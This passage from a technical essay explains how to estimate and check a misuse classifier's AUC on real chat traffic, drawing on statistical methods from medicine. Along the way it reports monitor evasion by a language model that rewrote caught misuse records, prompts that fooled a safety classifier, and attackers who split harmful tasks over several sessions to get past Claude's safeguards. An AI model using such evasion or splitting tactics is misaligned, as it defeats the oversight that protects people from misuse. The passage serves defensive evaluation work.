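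Evaluators can also rewrite stored attacks to see how far the scores fall, but they need to check that the new version is still harmful. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a language model edited records of AI agents' misuse that a monitor had caught, with feedback from the monitor after each attempt. Within five attempts, it got past one monitor on 5 of 40 records containing planted instructions and 2 of 40 in which a harmful task had been split into steps. Freely rewriting the whole record removed the harm 30% to 60% of the time, and in those cases a lower score shows only that the record became more benign. The researchers call the evasion results evidence about a constrained attack, not an estimate of evasion by a live adversary, who could have the agent do something different.

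### Watching traffic for a change

An operator might want to keep relying on old labels until a monitor detects a change in traffic. Leong tested such a monitor on four safety classifiers and five types of shift. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It raised a valid alarm in 86.8% of 800 runs. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 messages after the change. Every run eventually produced an alarm, but some runs failed because the alarm came too early or the monitor also raised one on unchanged traffic.

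That success rate was measured on a change much larger than adaptation would cause. Each stream began with 500 benign prompts and then switched to 300 mostly harmful ones. Leong says the experiment tests detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy.

When harmful prompts were mixed with benign ones, they had to reach 20% of messages before the monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time. Methods that add up small deviations over time reached that detection rate at 4%, after about 930 messages, in a simulation that started them at the moment of the change. A misuse rate of 0.1% is 40 times lower than that 4%. In the example with two normal distributions, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need about 13 million messages for the expected gap to reach the usual 5% significance cutoff, even with the reference distribution known exactly and no change among benign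 users.

Successful evasion is harder still to detect, because it makes harmful messages score like benign ones. Leong streamed 22 prompts that had fooled the target classifier and ran a monitor on that classifier's scores. The monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. It raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs on Llama Guard's scores, which the same prompts pushed up. These counts are not reliable detection rates, because the runs reused the same 22 prompts and the software had cut the adversarial text from four of them. But one would expect fewer alarms on the target classifier's scores, since the prompts were chosen for scoring low on it.

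Labelling some traffic for the monitor helps only if the change is large enough. Priye and colleagues' monitor used two signals and had labels for 5% of traffic. When 2.5% of the confident answers became wrong, its detection rate within 2,000 checks was 11.3%. If misuse is 0.1% of traffic, then even if every attacker evades the classifier, the change affects only 0.1% of messages, a share 25 times smaller. Labelling a random sample would therefore be a poor way to detect it.

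### Requests spread over several messages

When attackers split requests across several messages, the AUC should compare attempts at misuse with benign users' activity, rather than compare individual messages. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and split 300 of them into ten harmless-looking messages each. The classifier ranks the 700 undivided requests above benign traffic 92% of the time and can't distinguish the 3,000 fragments from benign messages. If reviewers label each message by its appearance, the fragments count as benign and the AUC is 0.92. If they label every part of an attack as misuse, fragments make up 81% of misuse messages and the AUC is 0.58. Both figures are correct for their labels, but neither is the probability that an attempt at misuse outranks a benign user's activity, and reweighting messages can't turn either figure into that probability.

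Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts is common among the cases Anthropic describes. Weapons developers split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed its full purpose. An Iranian group that built surveillance tools broke its projects into individually benign web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Labelling whole conversations isn't enough in such cases.

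*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) proposes defences that record each user's requests and block the user once the accumulated evidence suggests misuse. To estimate the AUC of such a defence, an evaluator would score and label accounts. A red-team set of single prompts would not help because it contains no user histories.

Accounts are an imperfect unit too. The paper acknowledges that attackers may rotate accounts, and the Iranian group used free accounts spread over 16 organisations. Several people can also share one account. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on poxviruses to an account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A label on that account would describe a mixture of people. An operator can group accounts that share payment details or infrastructure,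 but the groups will contain mistakes, and changing the grouping will change the AUC.

### Benign users who reword or leave

People with legitimate requests also react to a classifier. Suppose half of security professionals leave because of mistaken refusals, while attackers stay. If 1% of security messages were misuse before, about 2% are now. The old labels understate this rate, so the covariate-shift assumption fails. If the professionals stay and learn to phrase their requests so that they score lower, the score condition fails for benign requests instead.

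Either reaction can raise the AUC. In the two-normal example, if benign users' mean score falls from 0 to −0.5 and attackers change nothing, the AUC rises from 0.921 to 0.961. An estimate that relies on old benign messages will not reflect the improvement.

A change in benign users' behaviour is the easiest adaptation to correct for. The estimate described earlier that uses unlabelled traffic as the benign class includes the new behaviour as soon as it appears in the logs, but it still needs the right misuse messages.

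Benign variation makes monitoring harder. Leong calibrated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on one collection of benign prompts and then ran it on a mixture of ordinary questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%. The 23.4% may be an underestimate, because Leong had removed prompts that the classifier scored as harmful, including 62% of the creative writing. A monitor on real traffic is therefore likely to raise false alarms when users do more creative writing and to miss improvements in attacks.

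### A new model under the same classifier

Scores can also change because the operator replaces the language model. An activation probe takes the model's internal activations as input, so an update can alter the score of every message even if no user has adapted. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, with 18 comparisons covering 16 updates of public models. They trained each probe on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new model.

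The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. But the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, because the updates mostly raised or lowered harmful and benign scores together. In the comparison where false alarms fell, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.973.

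Most of the large changes came from the first group of updates, nearly all of which turned a base model into one trained to follow instructions. The second group consisted mainly of later training steps and new versions of instruction-following models, and six of its nine comparisons stayed within a factor of two. Shire and Kim caution that the groups also differed in their data and input format, so the type of update may not explain the gap.

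Mixing scores from before and after a classifier update can bias the AUC estimate even when the true AUC is stable. Suppose an update raises every score in the two-normal example by one point. The true AUC is still 0.921, but an analyst who compares the labelled misuse's old scores with the traffic's new scores will get 0.760. The score condition fails because the two sets of scores come from different versions of the classifier.

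The repair takes much less work than it does after any change by attackers. The operator runs the labelled messages through the new model and keeps the old labels, if they depend on the messages and not on the model's replies. To restore the false-alarm rate, it can reset the threshold using stored benign prompts. This worked in all nine of the first group's comparisons. But the stored prompts must be clean. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 prompts in a set of 1,000 with harmful ones chosen for their high scores, the reset threshold was so high that the probe flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

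## How wrong can a reweighted AUC be, and what would show it?

Unlabelled traffic can't show whether the covariate-shift assumption or the score condition holds. An analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how far the AUC would move if one of them failed by a stated amount. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) suggests asking how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to reverse a study's conclusion. For a misuse classifier, the conclusion is usually a decision, such as whether to launch. If the operator requires an AUC of at least 0.85 on traffic before launching, the analyst should report the smallest violation that would bring it below 0.85.

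Many published sensitivity analyses don't test whether the measured covariates are enough. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations* reviews 20 medical studies that carried an estimate from one population to another. Twelve reported a sensitivity analysis, but most of these changed the covariates, the target population or the estimator. Each version still assumed that the measured covariates were enough, so the results could agree and all be wrong.

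### Tilting the odds of misuse

Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, drop the covariate-shift assumption and use exponential tilting instead. For a binary label, this multiplies all the odds by one constant, like the earlier correction for a known misuse rate:

odds of misuse given *v*, traffic = exp(η) × odds of misuse given *v*, labelled set.

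At η = 0 the covariate-shift assumption holds. At η = 0.7 every kind of message has about twice the odds of misuse in traffic that it has in the labelled set. Unlabelled traffic can't determine η, so the analyst tries a range of values. If the label model gives a message probability *m*, the tilted probability is

*m*_η = e^η *m* ÷ (1 − *m* + e^η *m*).

The paper gives two estimators for measures that average a loss over cases, such as squared error. The plug-in estimator uses the tilted probabilities to calculate each target case's expected loss, then averages those losses. The augmented estimator adds a weighted correction from the labelled cases, much like the doubly robust estimator described earlier. It works with flexible models, but its standard form is not doubly robust. The tilt uses the label model, so a wrong label model biases the estimate even when the weights are right. Another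 version is doubly robust but requires a simpler model for the weights.

The analyst can choose the range for η from plausible values of the outcome's overall rate in the target, since each rate implies one η. Steingrimsson and colleagues did this for a model predicting death within ten years of heart surgery. Their source was patients who had declined to join a randomised trial, and their target was patients in the trial. In the source 18.6% had died, so they considered rates from half to double that, which gave values of η from −0.95 to 1.25. Over this range, the estimated Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, ran from 0.11 to 0.27. The published version applies the method to lung cancer screening.

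### Why the tilt has to vary with the score

The 2023 paper leaves the AUC to future work, and a constant tilt would be nearly useless for it when misuse is rare. Putting the tilted probabilities into the earlier label-model estimate gives

θ̂(η) = Σₖ Σₗ *m*_η,ₖ(1 − *m*_η,ₗ)*h*ₖₗ ÷ Σₖ Σₗ *m*_η,ₖ(1 − *m*_η,ₗ).

When *m* is small, *m*_η is close to e^η *m* and 1 − *m*_η is close to 1, so the factor e^η cancels between the numerator and the denominator. In the two-normal example, with misuse at 0.1% of traffic and a label model that uses the score, multiplying every message's odds of misuse by ten raises the misuse rate to about 0.85% but lowers the AUC only from 0.921 to 0.912. An analyst who varied η alone would wrongly conclude that the AUC was reliable.

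The AUC is sensitive to a different error, which is misuse in traffic scoring lower than the labelled misuse. A tilt of exp(*c* − *gs*) represents this, because it shifts misuse towards low scores when *g* is positive. The analyst multiplies each labelled misuse message's weight by exp(−*gs*ᵢ):

θ̂(*g*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ exp(−*gs*ᵢ) *w*ⱼ*h*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ exp(−*gs*ᵢ) *w*ⱼ.

The constant *c* cancels. The benign weights stay as they were, because unlabelled traffic already shows how benign messages score.

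In the two-normal example, misuse scores have a density proportional to exp{−½(*s* − 2)²}. Multiplying this density by exp(−*gs*) and completing the square gives a normal density with mean 2 − *g* and the same variance, so the AUC is Φ{(2 − *g*)/√2}. The last column shows the fraction of the misuse sample's effective size that remains after tilting, exp(−*g*²).

| *g* | Mean misuse score | AUC | Effective size remaining |
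|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.921 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.856 | 78% |
| 0.53 | 1.47 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 37% |

The launch decision changes at a *g* of about 0.53, meaning the classifier meets the requirement unless real misuse scores more than about half a standard deviation below the weighted labelled misuse. The shrinking effective size is also a warning. Tilting can only give more weight to low-scoring misuse that is already labelled, so if the set has none, no value of *g* can represent it.

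Knowing the misuse rate doesn't narrow the range for *g*, because for any *g* some value of *c* reproduces that rate. The range has to come from evidence about scores. For example, the AUC of Fomin's Llama probe fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on datasets left out of training. If scores were normal with equal variances, that drop would correspond to a *g* of about 1.8, more than three times the value that changes the decision here. The drop indicates how badly unfamiliar misuse might score, but not the typical error of a reweighted estimate.

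Medicine has a broader record of how far AUCs move between settings. In *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,603 external tests of 469 cardiovascular models. The standard deviation of a model's true AUC between settings averaged 0.055. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a 95% prediction interval for the AUC in a new setting extends at least 0.1 either way, however many tests have already been done. One model for patients with angina had an AUC of 0.82 in its first external test, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 0.87. After nine tests, its pooled AUC was 0.69, and the prediction interval for another setting ran from 0.50 to 0.89.

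These AUCs are unweighted, and good weights should remove some of the variation. AUCs near 1 also have less room to rise. Still, if nobody has tested a classifier on labelled traffic, I would want a reason before accepting a sensitivity range that extends much less than 0.1 below the estimate.

### Worst-case bounds over parts of the data

The tilt describes one pattern of error, whereas a worst-case bound covers every pattern within a stated limit. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask how badly a model could do on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. A distribution *Q* counts as such a subpopulation of *P* if

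*P* = *aQ* + (1 − *a*)*Q*′ for some *a* ≥ α and some other distribution *Q*′.

The analyst chooses the attributes *Z* that may define a subpopulation. If μ(*Z*) is the average loss among cases with attributes *Z*, the worst subpopulation is the share α of cases with the highest μ(*Z*), and the bound is the average of μ(*Z*) over those cases. Nobody observes μ(*Z*) directly, so Li and colleagues train a model to predict the loss from *Z* and correct the bound for that model's errors.

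Their method averages a loss computed on each case. It also works for the AUC if the benign messages are held fixed, because each misuse message's loss is then the share of benign traffic that scores higher than it does. The table applies this to the two-normal example, using the score itself to define the subpopulation.

| Smallest share of misuse considered | Worst-case AUC |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.92 |
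| 50% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.59 |

An operator that can't settle on a share can instead find the smallest share for which the worst case is still acceptable. For a required AUC of 0.85, that share is about half. A smaller share would be better because it would mean the classifier also does well on smaller groups of attacks.

The bound assumes that the subpopulation is part of the labelled data, so it doesn't cover new kinds of attack. It also assumes that cases with the same *Z* have the same losses in traffic as in the labelled data. If *Z* records only the attack family and the AUC is at least 0.89 against every family, the worst-case AUC is also at least 0.89, but only if each family scores in traffic as it does in the labelled set. A bound based on coarse attributes can therefore be reassuring because it assumes much of what is in doubt.

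*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) limits how far outcomes given the covariates may differ between a clinical trial and its target population, and calculates a worst-case interval for each value of the limit, Λ. A similar limit for misuse might let the share of misuse at any score be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction. In the two-normal example, that limit would give a worst-case AUC of 0.86.

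The worst case found by worst-case analysis may be unrealistic. In a medical example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), the worst distribution makes doctors less likely to order a test for sick patients and more likely to order it for healthy ones. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) narrows the search by letting some variables shift while holding the distribution of others fixed. Unrealistic worst cases are less of a concern for misuse, where the worst case is that attacks concentrate at low scores, which is what attackers are trying to achieve.

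### Predicting labels that the analyst has held back

To find out whether reweighting works, an analyst has to predict an AUC from one set of labels and check it against labels not used in the prediction. Sensitivity analysis can't show whether the method works.

The easiest test uses two labelled sources and treats one as if it were unlabelled traffic. In medical research, El-Hay and Yanover (2022) did this in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, using calibration weights to predict a model's AUC on outside data. In simulations with 5,000 cases, the AUC was about 0.85 on the original data and 0.73 on the outside data. The prediction missed by 0.011 on average when correlations between features barely differed between the two datasets, and by 0.043 when they differed strongly. The weights matched averages that didn't include those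 correlations.

El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023), in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, then tried the method on five US health databases. With dozens of medical features, the weighted AUC was usually closer to the true AUC than the unweighted one, but with only age and sex it was sometimes further away. In some of those cases, the richer features had failed the method's checks and so produced no estimate, suggesting a mismatch that age and sex were too coarse to reveal. A later study, *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, again used five US sources and found AUC errors of no more than 0.03 in 95% of cases.

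These results come from an easier problem than the operator's. The researchers corrected each class separately by matching averages for patients with the outcome and for patients without it. The operator can't calculate the averages for misuse from unlabelled traffic.

Fomin's public datasets would allow a similar test for prompt classifiers, but only on the six that contain both malicious and benign prompts, because AUC is undefined on the others. When each of the six was left out of training, the Llama probe's accuracy on it ranged from 63% to 97%, which leaves plenty of variation for the weights to explain. Reweighting passes the test only if it predicts the held-out AUCs better than the unweighted estimate does.

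With several labelled sources, we can also estimate the AUC for the same traffic from each one and compare the results. Steingrimsson and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on meta-analysis that if the estimates differ by more than chance allows, at least one assumption is wrong, though the data can't show which source is at fault. Agreement is less conclusive, because three red-team sets written before launch may give similar estimates if they all lack the wording that attackers adopted afterwards.

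A stronger test is to use the red-team set to predict the AUC in last quarter's labelled audit. The analyst calculates the reweighted AUC from red-team labels and that quarter's unlabelled traffic, records it, and only then looks at the audit labels. The audit should be a sample with known selection odds, as described earlier, rather than a list of cases the abuse team confirmed. *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status* (2024) warns that standard AUC estimates can be biased when the chance of confirming a patient's disease status depends on that status.

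If the prediction fails, comparing the audited misuse with the weighted labelled misuse can help explain why. A different mix of topics suggests that the weights are wrong. Lower scores within the same topics suggest that the score condition doesn't hold, and the size of the gap gives a starting value of *g* for the next quarter. If audited misuse averages 0.4 standard deviations below the weighted labelled misuse, a sensitivity range that stops at 0.2 is too narrow.

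To test whether attackers adapted to a new classifier, the operator can compare audits from before and after its introduction, scoring both periods' messages with the new classifier. Suppose the reweighted AUC is 0.92 in both periods, while the audits give 0.91 before the change and 0.79 after it. The estimate's error grew from 0.01 to 0.13, which suggests that attackers adapted in ways the covariates don't capture. An unrelated event could have caused the same drop. Introducing the classifier for a random half of accounts would help to rule that out, although attackers with accounts in both halves would weaken the comparison.

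### How large an audit has to be

An audit's precision depends mainly on how much misuse it finds, because benign messages are plentiful. In the two-normal example with an AUC of 0.76, the share of benign traffic that a misuse message outscores has a standard deviation of 0.24 across misuse messages, and 30 confirmed misuse messages give a standard error of 0.043. A common formula that assumes exponentially distributed scores gives 0.051. If we plan for a standard error of 0.05, the gap between 0.76 and 0.92 is more than three standard errors, so 30 misuse messages are enough to distinguish the two AUCs.

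Detecting smaller errors takes far more misuse messages. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the AUC is below a predicted 0.921, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| True AUC | Normal scores | Exponential scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.760 | 17 | 24 |
| 0.856 | 61 | 103 |
| 0.900 | about 390 | about 730 |

The calculation treats the prediction as exact. If the reweighted AUC has a standard error of 0.04 and the audit's AUC has one of 0.043, the standard error of the difference is 0.059, and the 0.16 gap is 2.7 standard errors. The counts also assume equal weights, so an audit that samples by score should use the effective number of misuse messages instead of the raw count. At a misuse rate of 1 in 1,000, finding 30 misuse messages in a simple random sample takes about 30,000 labels.

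Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) found in *External validation of clinical prediction models* that simulation was more reliable than rules of thumb for choosing the size of a validation study. An operator can simulate audits by sampling from its labelled misuse scores, reweighted so that the AUC equals the value it wants to be able to detect.

### What to report

Researchers often don't state what their performance figures are meant to describe. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) reviews 90 publications from 2021 that appeared to test a clinical model on outside data. Only 55.6% specifically described the goal of the test or the kind of transfer it examined. Under the paper's framework, researchers state the task, model, performance measures, population, context and technical requirements, so that readers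 can see how the test differs from the intended use.

Readers of a reweighted AUC also need the unweighted AUC, because the gap between the two shows how much the estimate depends on the weights. They need the effective sample size for each class and should be told if there was no audit. The entries below are illustrative.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target | All messages to the chat service in September 2026, with the policy and classifier versions named |
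| Covariates | Topic, language, length, and the share of messages that are both long and about coding |
| Effective sample sizes | 31 of 1,000 misuse messages; 3,400 of 4,000 benign messages |
| Unweighted AUC | 0.97 |
| Weighted AUC | 0.92, standard error 0.03 |
| Sensitivity range | 0.92 at *g* = 0 to 0.76 at *g* = 1; below the required 0.85 from about *g* = 0.53 |
| Audit | 30 misuse messages in a random sample of September traffic; AUC 0.88, standard error 0.04 |
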